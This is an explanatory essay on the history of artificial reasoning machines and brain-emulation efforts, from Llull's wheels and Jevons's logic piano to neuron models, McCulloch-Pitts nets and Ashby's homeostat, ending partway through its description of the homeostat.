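# Historical attempts to build artificial minds and emulate brains, and what they imply for feasibility

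## What counts as building a mind or emulating a brain

People have tried to build machines that reason since the Middle Ages, and for about 170 years some have tried by modelling the nervous system. Their attempts include rotating paper discs that combined concepts, a nineteenth-century keyboard-operated machine that worked out logical conclusions, computer programs that proved theorems, and simulations of a fruit fly's brain. Many of these projects stopped well short of what their builders had promised. The builders had different aims, so what the record implies for future attempts depends on what each of them was trying to do.

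Some researchers wanted to build a machine that does what a mind does, such as drawing correct conclusions or winning at chess, using any mechanism that works. A symbolic program, which applies written rules to symbols that stand for things and statements, is a valid attempt of this kind whether or not the brain works that way. Others wanted to copy the mechanism of a brain, ideally one particular brain, and let the behaviour follow from the copy. Success at one aim need not bring success at the other. A chess program can beat every human player without its builders learning anything about neurons. A perfect copy of a worm's nervous system would be a major achievement in neuroscience, but it would do very little that people ordinarily call thinking.

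Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, belong with the machines that do what minds do. Schons (2025) points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that they now outdo people at many cognitive tasks with an architecture that has very little in common with brain tissue. Schons also led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a book-length survey of attempts to copy the brain's mechanism. Those attempts are harder to judge without some knowledge of neuroscience.

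### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It typically has branching input fibres called dendrites, a cell body, and an output fibre called the axon. Many neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long that travel down the axon. But in the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, most of the roughly 300 neurons seem to signal by smoothly varying voltages instead.

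A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. When a spike arrives there, the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make that cell more likely to fire a spike of its own, and inhibitory ones make it less likely. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, a single neuron can have anywhere from 1 to 100,000 synaptic inputs, and the strength of each depends on how much transmitter the axon releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has for it. Strengths can change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Gerstner and Kistler note in *Spiking Neuron Models* that one neuron in the cortex of a vertebrate often sends signals to more than 10,000 others.

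Neurons also influence one another less directly, through neuromodulators such as dopamine. These chemical signals change how neurons or synapses behave, often far beyond the synapse where a cell releases them. Even the worm has many neuromodulators. Its genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules), and researchers have matched peptides to receptors in 461 pairs.

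A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. A working model also needs parameters that the map does not supply, such as how strong each synapse is, at what voltage each cell fires, and how quickly it responds. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung suggested one way the number of parameters might be kept manageable. Neurons of the same type generally behave alike electrically, presumably because they distribute their ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) in the same way. If that holds, modellers could build one model for each type of cell instead of measuring every cell separately.

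### A neuron as an equation

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It is a point neuron: it treats the whole cell as a single unit with no shape. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, build their textbook outward from it, and the derivation in the book's section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* needs only school physics. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so it stores charge, like a capacitor of capacitance C. The insulation is imperfect, so charge also leaks out, as through a resistor of resistance R. A current I flowing into the cell therefore splits into a part that leaks and a part that charges the membrane:

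I = (V − V_rest)/R + C dV/dt

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is its value when there is no input, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. Multiplying through by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the usual form:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

The term −(V − V_rest) pulls the voltage back to rest, while the term R·I pushes it away. The time constant τ, which is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron, sets how fast the voltage changes. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the modeller adds a rule that records a spike and returns V to a reset value whenever V reaches a threshold.

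Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a model of this type for the fruit fly, and their numbers will do for an example. Rest and reset are both −52 millivolts (mV), the threshold is −45 mV, and τ is 20 milliseconds. After each spike the cell stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. Suppose a steady input with R·I = 10 mV. Starting from rest, the voltage follows

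V(t) = −52 + 10 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

with t in milliseconds. It has to climb 7 mV to fire, which happens when 1 − e^(−t/20) = 0.7, at t ≈ 24.1. Adding the 2.2 milliseconds of inactivity gives one spike every 26.3 milliseconds, or about 38 per second. Now weaken the input so that R·I = 6 mV. The voltage levels off at −46 mV, one millivolt short, and the cell never fires at all. Strengthen it to 14 mV and the cell fires about 62 times a second. Small errors in a parameter can thus make the difference between a busy neuron and a silent one. In the fly model, incoming spikes supply the push that R·I supplies here, and the modellers gave every synapse the same strength, 0.275 mV. They list that number as a free parameter: the wiring map does not contain it.

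A point neuron leaves out a good deal. Real dendrites branch and taper, and the voltage at the tip of one branch can differ from the voltage at the cell body. Notes on *Passive Properties* from the University of St Andrews explain that no simple formula covers a tree of this sort, so modellers cut it into small pieces, or compartments, and link them. Each compartment k then has its own equation, along the lines of

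C_k dV_k/dt = −I_ion,k + Σ g_kj (V_j − V_k) + I_k

where I_ion,k is the current through that piece's own ion channels, I_k is its outside input, and the sum adds up the current from each neighbouring piece j, in proportion to the voltage difference and to how easily current passes between them (g_kj). In such a compartment model it matters where on the tree an input lands. If the modeller also describes the channels in full, spikes arise from the currents themselves and nobody has to write in a threshold.

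More detailed models are harder to specify because every compartment adds parameters for its size, channels and links, and most of these are unknown for most cells. A second set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes gives another reason to prefer the simple model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic description of the channels, takes a lot of computation and cannot be solved on paper, and people who study networks often do not care which currents produced the spike.

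### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, takes the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator lets one computer run another's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. In the roadmap, a simulation mimics outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

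They also give a stricter definition, in which a system has a state x, a rule f that turns the current state and input into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

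The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

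Outward resemblance is therefore a weak test of emulation. One of the more ambitious success criteria on Sandberg and Bostrom's list is a "person emulation", which, in the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell apart from that person. A good enough model built from the person's diary might pass that test without simulating any neurons.

Requiring matching outputs could also rule out genuine copies. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original are doing different things. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and suggest requiring only that the copy behave in a way the original might have. It will do so if the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

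It is harder to say what "suitable level of description" means. A network of integrate-and-fire cells can reproduce the pattern of spikes without modeling the underlying chemistry. Whether it is an emulation depends on whether the chemistry affects the spikes in ways the simple equation misses. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on an assumption they call scale separation, which is that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer details matter only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, since an emulator can track bits and ignore the individual currents, but turbulent fluids lack it. If brains turned out to be like turbulence at every level, they say, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

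Nobody knows which level of detail would suffice to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven, from the abstract modules of "classic AI" (level 1) to quantum interactions (level 11). Level 4 is integrate-and-fire networks, level 5 is compartment models, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. An informal poll of the small invited group at their workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, but the 2025 survey still treats this as a question for experiments to settle.

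### The minimum for an emulation

The 2025 survey turns the distinction into a checklist, with grades on each dimension from pure simulation upwards. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's web edition (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), states the minimum more briefly. The table combines the two.

| Dimension | Low end of the scale | High end of the scale | Minimum for an emulation |
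|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or invented wiring | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Approximately all of the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Several types |
| Neuron model | Units that do not spike | Compartment models | Point neurons |
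| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Connections that grow and disappear | None named |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | None named |
| Timing | No time, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

The last column leaves plasticity and neuromodulators blank, so a model could pass without plasticity, which it needs to form lasting memories, or without neuromodulators, which are a channel of communication. Schons's standard for a "biologically faithful" emulation is much higher. It requires full plasticity, compartment models, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body, and no existing model meets it.

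A model can meet the minimum without being accurate, because the survey treats accuracy, or how well the model's predictions match a real animal, as a separate measurement. A model with every synapse in the right place but every synaptic strength wrong would still qualify as a candidate.

Under the survey's original definition, a whole brain emulation includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it copies. Zanichelli and colleagues later raised this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The 2024 fly model covers over 127,000 of roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, so it meets the original threshold but not the later one.

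### Recording, mapping and running

To build an emulation, researchers have to record a brain's activity, map its structure, and run the resulting model in a body.

Researchers record neurons mostly with calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so they alter the animal's genes to make its neurons produce a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. The method captures many cells at once, but it is slow. One common version of the protein takes about 60 milliseconds to reach half its peak brightness and about 150 to fade by half, so spikes a few milliseconds apart blur together. No laboratory has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time while distinguishing each one. According to the survey, the best coverage is roughly half of the worm's neurons and around 80% of the larval zebrafish's. Recording alone also leaves it unclear whether one neuron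 drives another or both follow a third. To find out, experimenters use optogenetics. They make chosen neurons sensitive to light, use light to switch them on or off, and watch what changes elsewhere.

Mapping requires a dead brain. Technicians stain it, cut it up and image it, usually with electron microscopes, at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. A cubic millimetre of tissue yields about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of images. Software traces each neuron from image to image, but it mistakenly joins separate cells and splits single ones. People then correct these errors. This proofreading typically costs far more than the imaging.

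Running the model means choosing equations, setting the parameters and computing the result. It also means embodiment, which is connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body so that its outputs change its later inputs, as a fly's view changes when it turns its head. Without a body, the model's builders can test only a fraction of what the real brain does.

The three requirements on Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 list were scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and simulating the result. They expected the interpretation step to supply the parameters as well as the wiring, and they did not list recording a living brain. The 2025 list puts that recording first because a scan of dead tissue leaves so much undetermined.

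### Three senses of "feasible"

People who disagree about whether brain emulation is feasible are often answering different questions.

The usual argument that brain emulation is possible in principle starts from the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised, general-purpose computer) can compute any function that a physical process can. If a brain's activity is such a function, then a computer can in principle compute it. Sandberg and Bostrom caution that even if this is true, the computation may be too large for any machine that people could build.

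A more practical question is whether someone with enough money could build an emulation using known methods. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the survey team's summary, estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as that of a fly, bee or small fish, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Calling the methods "known" is a slight stretch, because nobody has yet recorded a complete brain. The estimate also comes from a document that appeals to potential funders.

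In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported scientists' estimates that full emulation would take three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and a few decades for a human brain. The institute employs one of the survey's authors, so this forecast comes in part from people who hope to do the work.

A claim about a date is the boldest of these and the easiest to refute. If a team promises a brain in ten years and hasn't built one by then, the date was wrong. The failure is evidence about the cost estimate only if the team had the money and data that the estimate assumed, and it is hardly evidence about whether emulation is possible in principle. Showing that emulation is impossible in principle would take different evidence, such as a demonstration that brains have no scale separation at any level a computer could handle.

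## Logic machines from Llull's wheels to Jevons's logic piano

The inventors of the earliest reasoning machines expected to reach correct conclusions by using a device to combine ideas systematically, and their machines had nothing to do with brains.

### Llull's wheels

Ramon Llull (1232–1316), a largely self-taught thinker from Majorca, wanted to convert Muslims and Jews to Christianity by argument. In about 1274 he devised a method he called the *Ars* ("Art"), which he revised for over thirty years. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramon Llull* (2017) explains, he started from principles that all three religions accepted, such as God's goodness and greatness, rather than from the Trinity or the Incarnation, which his opponents rejected. He hoped that anyone who accepted these principles would have to accept Christian doctrine too after seeing what followed from them.

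The later versions of the Art use nine letters, from B to K. B stands for goodness and C for greatness, but each letter also stands for a relation, a question, a subject, a virtue and a vice, depending on where it appears. The most famous figure has three concentric discs with the nine letters round the edge of each and a knotted cord through the middle. Turning the discs lines up the letters in threes. Nine letters give 84 sets of three (9 × 8 × 7 ÷ 6). Llull could read each letter in a set as either a principle or a relation, so each set had six meanings. Taking these three at a time gives 20 combinations per set and 1,680 in all, the total that Eco (2016) reports in *The Ars Magna by Ramon Llull*.

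According to Gardner (1958), in *Logic Machines and Diagrams*, Llull thought the wheels' combinations supplied building blocks from which a person could construct valid arguments. He did not think that turning a wheel proved anything. But the wheels give no guidance about which combinations to accept. Eco uses the example of whether the world is eternal. The combinations suggest that if it were, its goodness would be eternal too, and there would be no evil in it. Llull replied that there plainly is evil, so the world is not eternal. The argument is respectable, but its decisive premise comes from experience, and Llull already regarded the eternity of the world as a heresy. Eco concludes that the Art was a way to find and remember arguments for a thesis its user already held.

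Gardner is harsher. He thinks Llull chose basic categories that already contained the dogmas he wanted to establish, which made his proofs circular. This mattered more because Llull was trying to persuade non-Christians. In 1293 he took the method to Tunis to convince the city's scholars of their errors, and the authorities imprisoned and then expelled him.

### Leibniz's alphabet of thought

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz read Llull as a young man and saw a use for his method in formal logic. In a 1666 dissertation, he listed every possible combination of premises and conclusion in a syllogism, the traditional form of argument in which two premises link three terms. He then struck out the invalid ones. Gardner remarks that the result would have been familiar to Aristotle. But two centuries later, Jevons built a machine that used the same procedure of listing every case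 and eliminating the bad ones.

Leibniz's larger plan had two parts. The first was an alphabet of human thought, a stock of simple concepts from which all others could be composed. The second was a calculus, a set of rules for manipulating symbols for these concepts without attending to what they meant. In drafts from 1679 he tried using numbers as the symbols. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "man", defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. "All men are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2, so someone could check it by arithmetic without knowing what the words mean.

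The Borges Center's *Leibniz* notes that Leibniz expected his symbolic language to settle even moral and metaphysical questions. Two philosophers who disagreed would sit down with their slates and say to each other, "Let us calculate."

Leibniz wanted to settle nearly every question, a broader aim than Llull's of settling which religion was true. Dividing 6 by 2 is easy, but somebody must first establish that "man" really is "rational" times "animal", and do the same for every other concept. Leibniz knew this, and *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) describes how his symbolic language depended on an encyclopedia of all human knowledge, arranged in logical order and starting from definitions of the simplest terms. He never finished the encyclopedia. Later logicians produced working calculi, but outside logic and mathematics there is still no agreed list of simplest concepts.

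### Stanhope's sliding panels

Charles Stanhope (1753–1816), an English earl who also designed a printing press and a calculating machine, tackled a much smaller problem with his Demonstrator, which draws conclusions from two premises. He made the first model in 1775 and tried several circular designs. The Science Museum's *Stanhope square demonstrator, c.1805* dates the square version, the easiest to explain, to about thirty years later.

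It is a small block of mahogany with a brass face and a square window in the middle. The window represents everything covered by the term the two premises share. A grey panel representing one of the other two terms slides in from the left, and a transparent red glass panel representing the other slides in from the right. If the panels have to overlap, a conclusion follows.

In the premises "all A are B" and "all B are C", the shared term is B, so the window stands for all the Bs. Every B is a C, so the user pushes the C panel across the whole window. The As are some of the Bs, so the A panel covers only part of it. Wherever the A panel stops, it lies entirely over the C panel, so all A are C.

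The device also works with numbers. In Gardner's example, 8 of 10 pictures are abstract and 4 of the same 10 are by Picasso. The user covers eight tenths of the window from the left and four tenths from the right. The panels overlap by two tenths, so at least two pictures are abstract Picassos. Stanhope's rule for every case was to add the two panels and subtract the window, here 8 + 4 − 10 = 2.

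Stanhope feared that somebody would publish an imitation before he finished his book on logic. He showed a few chapters to acquaintances and asked a friend not to discuss the method. The book never appeared, and the Demonstrator stayed almost unknown until the clergyman Robert Harley described it in a journal in 1879.

### Jevons's method and his machine

William Stanley Jevons (1835–1882), better known as an economist, built on the work of the mathematician George Boole, who had shown in 1847 and 1854 how to treat logic as a kind of algebra. Jevons admired Boole's results but disliked the algebra, and he found a way to reach the same conclusions by elimination alone.

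The method starts with a list of every combination of the terms and their opposites. Jevons used a capital letter for a term and a small letter for its absence, so that AbC means "A, not B, and C". Three terms give eight combinations. The user then goes through the premises and strikes out every combination that conflicts with one of them. Here is the argument from the previous example:

| Combination | "All A are B" | "All B are C" | Result |
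|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | consistent | consistent | stays |
| ABc | consistent | conflicts | out |
| AbC | conflicts | consistent | out |
| Abc | conflicts | consistent | out |
| aBC | consistent | consistent | stays |
| aBc | consistent | conflicts | out |
| abC | consistent | consistent | stays |
| abc | consistent | consistent | stays |

Four combinations remain. The only one with A is ABC, which also has C, so all A are C. The list also shows that anything that is not C is neither A nor B, because the only remaining combination without C is abc.

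This procedure requires no insight, and Jevons tried to remove the labour as well. He had the combinations engraved on a slate, then put them on slips of wood with pins so that a ruler could lift out a whole group at once. Finally he hired a clockmaker in Salford to build a machine. After two failed attempts, they had a working one in 1869. It looked like an upright piano about three feet high and handled four terms.

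The logic piano has 21 keys. Sixteen are for the letters A, a, B, b and so on up to d, with one set on the left for the subject of a sentence and another on the right for what the sentence asserts about it. The other five are for "is", "or" on each side, a full stop, and clearing the machine. Jevons wrote "all A are B" as A = AB, so the user presses A on the left, then "is", then A and B on the right, then the full stop. Rods and pulleys move the combinations of letters that conflict with the premise out of sight, and the face of the machine shows the rest. If the premises contradict each other, at least one letter disappears from the face altogether.

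Stanhope's device solved problems in formal logic more than ninety years before Jevons's logic piano, or about sixty years before it if only the square model counts. Some writers still call the piano the first logic machine. Barrett and Connell, in *Jevons and the Logic 'Piano'*, describe it as "conceivably the world's first machine for doing logic inference". Jevons wrote that he had found no earlier suggestion of a reasoning machine, apart from a satire by Jonathan Swift and an impractical proposal from 1851. He could hardly have known about Stanhope's device, which was still a family possession.

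Gardner makes a narrower claim for Jevons, that his machine was the first that could solve a complicated problem faster than a person could without it. This is plausible, but the best evidence is Jevons's own report that a minute or two at the keys replaced pages of Boole's calculations, and Boole's algebra was a slow method to compare it with. The machine was probably slower than an unaided reader on a simple syllogism, as one of its critics soon pointed out.

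### Why the list gets out of hand

Each new term doubles the number of combinations, because everything already on the list now comes in two versions, with the new term and without it. For n terms there are 2^n combinations. Suppose that somebody can check one each second:

| Terms | Combinations | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
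| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

Faster machinery helps less than one might expect. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would finish thirty terms in about a second but would need more than 36 years for sixty.

Jevons soon ran into this problem, finding the slate hardly usable beyond six terms. Gardner says that Jevons considered a ten-term machine but gave up when he realised it would fill a wall of his study. Barrett and Connell give the number as sixteen. Ten is more likely, since sixteen terms would mean 65,536 combinations, probably too many to fit on a study wall.

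The growth comes from Jevons's decision to list every combination of terms, which many problems do not require. A chain of premises running from "all A are B" to "all Y are Z" has 26 terms and therefore about 67 million combinations, yet a child can see that all A are Z by following the chain. Unlike the child, the logic piano has no way to pick the next useful step. For this reason, the Logic Theorist, a program of the 1950s, used rules of thumb to search for proofs.

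### Could a machine originate anything?

The best-known nineteenth-century verdict on thinking machines predates the logic piano and concerns the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never built. Ada Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator* (1843) is a long commentary on an account of the engine by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea. In a passage that MacTutor's *Ada Lovelace* reproduces, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She saw its role as helping people use what they already knew.

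She meant this as a warning against exaggerated hopes, but she did not think the engine was only for arithmetic. Slides from the Australian National University quote her suggestion that it might act on things other than numbers if their relations to one another could be expressed in the right abstract form. Logic is an obvious candidate, and Jevons made the connection. His 1870 paper to the Royal Society, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026), cited Babbage's work as a sign that the mind could create "its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine". He told the Society that his own machine reduced logical deduction to "a purely mechanical form".

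The Society's referee, Thomas Archer Hirst, recommended publication, but *Logical Piano Lessons* (Dunning, 2022) reports that some contemporaries did not think the machine automated anything especially difficult or worthwhile. Jevons himself expected little practical use for it, since people seldom need to solve complicated logical problems in ordinary life. But he valued it for teaching and as a demonstration that Boole's logic was superior to Aristotle's.

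In *Logical Machines* (1887), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was willing to say that machines reason. He said that a machine that argues from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C" needs only a mechanism in which event A causes event B and B causes C, so that A leads to C. He thought people do substantially the same thing when they construct an image in their heads and observe what happens in it.

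But Peirce also thought that every machine has two weaknesses. One is a lack of initiative, since it cannot find its own problems or choose between different ways of tackling them. His example was a theorem in geometry whose proof uses only a few simple premises but takes 70 or 80 steps. He could not see how a machine would find those steps. Even if it did, he added, it would still be doing only the specific kind of thing it was designed to do. He did not consider this a defect, because people want machines to do human business rather than their own.

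Peirce conflated two kinds of initiative here, choosing a problem and finding a route to its solution. His doubt about the second no longer holds, because AI systems now find long proofs that other programs check line by line. Lovelace's remark is harder to test this way because it depends on what counts as knowing how to order a machine to do something.

The other weakness was fixed capacity. Peirce thought that extending Jevons's machine beyond four letters would "complicate it intolerably", whereas a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper has no such limit. This is a fair criticism of the logic piano, but it does not obviously apply to machines in general. In Peirce's comparison the paper removes the limit, and builders can give a machine the equivalent of more paper by adding memory.

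Peirce saw that some of the trouble lay in Jevons's design. Allan Marquand, an American logician, had built a rival machine that could work a simple syllogism by pressing two keys at once, twice, while Jevons's needed ten successive movements. Marquand also arranged the combinations in two dimensions, which made the result much easier to read. Peirce thought this machine could easily handle six letters.

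Arguments about relations such as "taller than" or "parent of" were harder to mechanize, because the same premises can combine in many ways to give different conclusions. Peirce thought a machine for such arguments was possible, but compared its first version to a hand-loom with many shuttles, which needs a weaver. Amini (2008), in *Logical machines*, sees in his remarks a premonition of Church's theorem, the 1936 result that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in the logic of relations. The resemblance is loose, because Peirce was worried about who would choose the steps, while Church's theorem applies equally to a person following fixed rules.

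### Turning a question into symbols

None of these devices could accept a question as people ordinarily ask it. Users of Stanhope's Demonstrator had to rewrite "no swans are green" as "all swans are some of the things that are not green" before they could move a panel. Gardner considers this so tedious that the device had little practical value. Jevons's machine had no efficient way to enter statements about "some" things, and users had to enter "A is the same as B" as two statements, one in each direction.

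Users also had to work out the conclusion from the machine's output. The philosopher F. H. Bradley objected in 1883 that the logic piano displays the combinations of terms consistent with the premises, but not the conclusion itself. Peirce made the same complaint, and thought it was much harder to pick the conclusion of a syllogism out of the columns than to draw it without the machine. Jevons admitted that his machine did not entirely replace conscious thought, since users still had to interpret the sentences, enter them correctly and gather the answer from the remaining combinations.

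One of Jevons's own examples, though its chemistry is doubtful, shows how much interpreting the user has to do: "All metals except gold and silver are opaque." Its four terms (metal, gold, silver, opaque) give sixteen combinations. The sentence directly asserts only that any metal other than gold and silver is opaque, which rules out one combination. Jevons thought the full meaning required three more premises: that gold is a metal and not opaque, that silver is a metal and not opaque, and that gold is not silver. These rule out ten more, but to supply them the user has to understand the word "except" and know that gold and silver are different metals.

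## Electrical and mechanical models of the nervous system, 1851 to 1951

In 1851 Alfred Smee, Surgeon to the Bank of England (Conscious Entities, 2016), made an impractical proposal that Jevons knew about. He thought the nervous system worked by electricity, and he wanted a machine that reasoned on the same principles.

Smee's *The process of thought adapted to words and language* described two devices, a relational machine and a differential machine. Very little was known about the brain at the time, and according to an account quoted by Ptak (2014), Smee had to rely on speculation instead of experiment. He could not build even part of his design. A full version might have taken up more space than London, according to History of Information's *Alfred Smee Speculates About a Logic Machine*.

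### Circuits that could be conditioned

By the 1910s, model builders had a more definite behaviour to imitate, which psychologists call conditioning. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had shown that a dog that regularly hears a bell before it gets food will come to salivate at the bell alone. Conditioning looked mechanical, but the psychologist William McDougall argued that no machine could change its behaviour through memory, so a machine that learned by conditioning would prove him wrong.

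The engineer S. Bent Russell designed an early device of this kind, which imitated simple forms of association, inhibition and habit. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi 1991) covers the attempts of the next two decades, many of them inspired by the American psychologist Clark Hull. In 1929 Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced a circuit in which a lamp stood for a dog's saliva, one push button for food, and two others for neutral signals such as a bell. Its memory consisted of U-shaped tubes of mercury and toluene. When a wire heated a tube, the toluene expanded and pushed the mercury up until it closed an electrical contact.

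At first only the food button lit the lamp. To train the machine, the operator held down the bell button for a couple of seconds, which heated the first tube until its contact closed. Pressing the food button then lit the lamp and sent current through that contact to heat a second tube. Once the mercury in the second tube touched a wire from the bell button, that button could light the lamp by itself, at least for a while.

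The circuit could also give the right result for the wrong reason. In Hull's theory, an animal trained with two signals together comes to respond to either one alone. The machine did this too, but Cordeschi points out that it would have responded to the second signal even if the operator had left that button out of the training. Anyone watching only the lamp would have wrongly concluded that the machine had learned this response from the training.

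In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson made a more detailed comparison. He hung an iron pendulum among three electromagnets of unequal strength, so that it swung to the strongest, and chose the weakest as the goal. Each visit to a wrong magnet reduced that magnet's strength by 30 units, and each visit to the goal increased the goal's strength by 10. The wrong magnets partly recovered between rounds. The pendulum reached the goal on the sixth attempt in the first round, then on the fourth, the second and the first. This sequence matched a table Hull had published five years earlier, which predicted how a hypothetical animal would learn. Ellson had designed the machine to reproduce that table, so the match showed that Hull's theory was definite enough to build but provided no evidence about real animals.

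Thomas Ross, an expert in electrical engineering, worked with the psychologist Stevenson Smith on a three-wheeled machine that ran through a maze. The maze had twelve forks, each with one dead end. On its first run the machine entered every dead end, backed out, and recorded the correct turns in the positions of twelve tabs on a rotating disc. On its second run it made no mistakes. Ross took this as an answer to people who said a machine could never learn, although such perfect recall is not much like an animal's.

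Hull hoped for much more than this. He wrote in 1929 that his new kind of automatic machine would transform engineering as much as steam and electricity had, and he later imagined a "psychic" machine with the freedom and spontaneity of an animal. The biophysicist Nicolas Rashevsky thought that a larger assembly of such circuits might learn a language, though only with "extraordinary expense and work". Hull dropped his plans for machines in the mid-1930s, for reasons not given in his published notebooks, and his approach never got beyond simple conditioning.

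### The neuron as a logic gate

Nobody supposed that the brain contained tubes of toluene. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the neuron itself, but a drastically simplified one. They made five assumptions:

- A neuron either fires or doesn't.
- It fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at nearly the same time.
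- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing.
- The wiring never changes.

With these assumptions, a neuron can act as a logic gate. Suppose neuron 3 needs two active synapses to fire, and neurons 1 and 2 each have one synapse on it. Time advances in steps of one synaptic delay.

| Neuron 1 at time t − 1 | Neuron 2 at time t − 1 | Active synapses | Neuron 3 at time t |
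|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | 0 | silent |
| fires | silent | 1 | silent |
| silent | fires | 1 | silent |
| fires | fires | 2 | fires |

Neuron 3 fires exactly when neurons 1 and 2 have both fired, so it is an AND gate. If neurons 1 and 2 have two synapses each on neuron 3, either can fire it alone, so it becomes an OR gate. If neuron 1 has two excitatory synapses and neuron 2 has an inhibitory one, neuron 3 computes "1 and not 2". By chaining such gates, McCulloch and Pitts could build a net for any logical combination of earlier inputs, provided that the combination is false when all the inputs are silent, because nothing in the net fires without input.

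Their own example models an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin only briefly, but feels only cold if it stays longer. In their net, a "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor has been active for two steps in a row. A "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor has just been active, or if the cold receptor was active and then stopped. A brief touch therefore produces heat and no cold. But the heat neuron also fires whenever a cold object leaves the skin, even after a long touch, which does not match their description of the illusion. The error hardly affects the mathematics, but it shows how easily a net can fit the cases its designer had in mind and fail on another.

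McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a net equipped with a tape, and with the means to read it and act on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without the tape, they said, a net with loops can compute some of those numbers but not all. They printed no proof, saying this was "easily shown", but the limit arises because a net has a finite number of firing patterns. A net of ten neurons has only 1,024, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. Peirce's reasoner needed plenty of paper for much the same reason. Later writers often credit McCulloch and Pitts with showing something broader, that networks of neurons can compute anything a computer can.

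McCulloch and Pitts were bolder about psychology, where they thought that specifying the net "would contribute all that could be achieved in that field". This was an ambitious claim for a theory with five assumptions, one of which rules out learning. They knew that real nets change with experience, and they proved that a fixed net with loops could replace one whose synapses change, but added that neither of them regarded this as a factual explanation of learning. A designer could use their theory to wire a net for a behaviour that the designer could already describe, but it gave no procedure by which a net could improve by itself. Learning rules for artificial neurons came later.

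### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House mental hospital in Gloucester, wanted a machine that would find its own wiring. He completed the homeostat in March 1948. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed.

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, starts with a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames or spit at them, but it eventually learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby defined an animal as adapted when its behaviour keeps the quantities that matter to it within safe limits. He wanted to explain how a brain finds such behaviour when no single part of it has information about whether the whole is doing well.

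The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. The unit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to how far the magnet has moved from the centre. Each unit sends its current to the other three, where it passes through a coil and pushes on the magnet. Two settings on each connection determine the strength and direction of the push.

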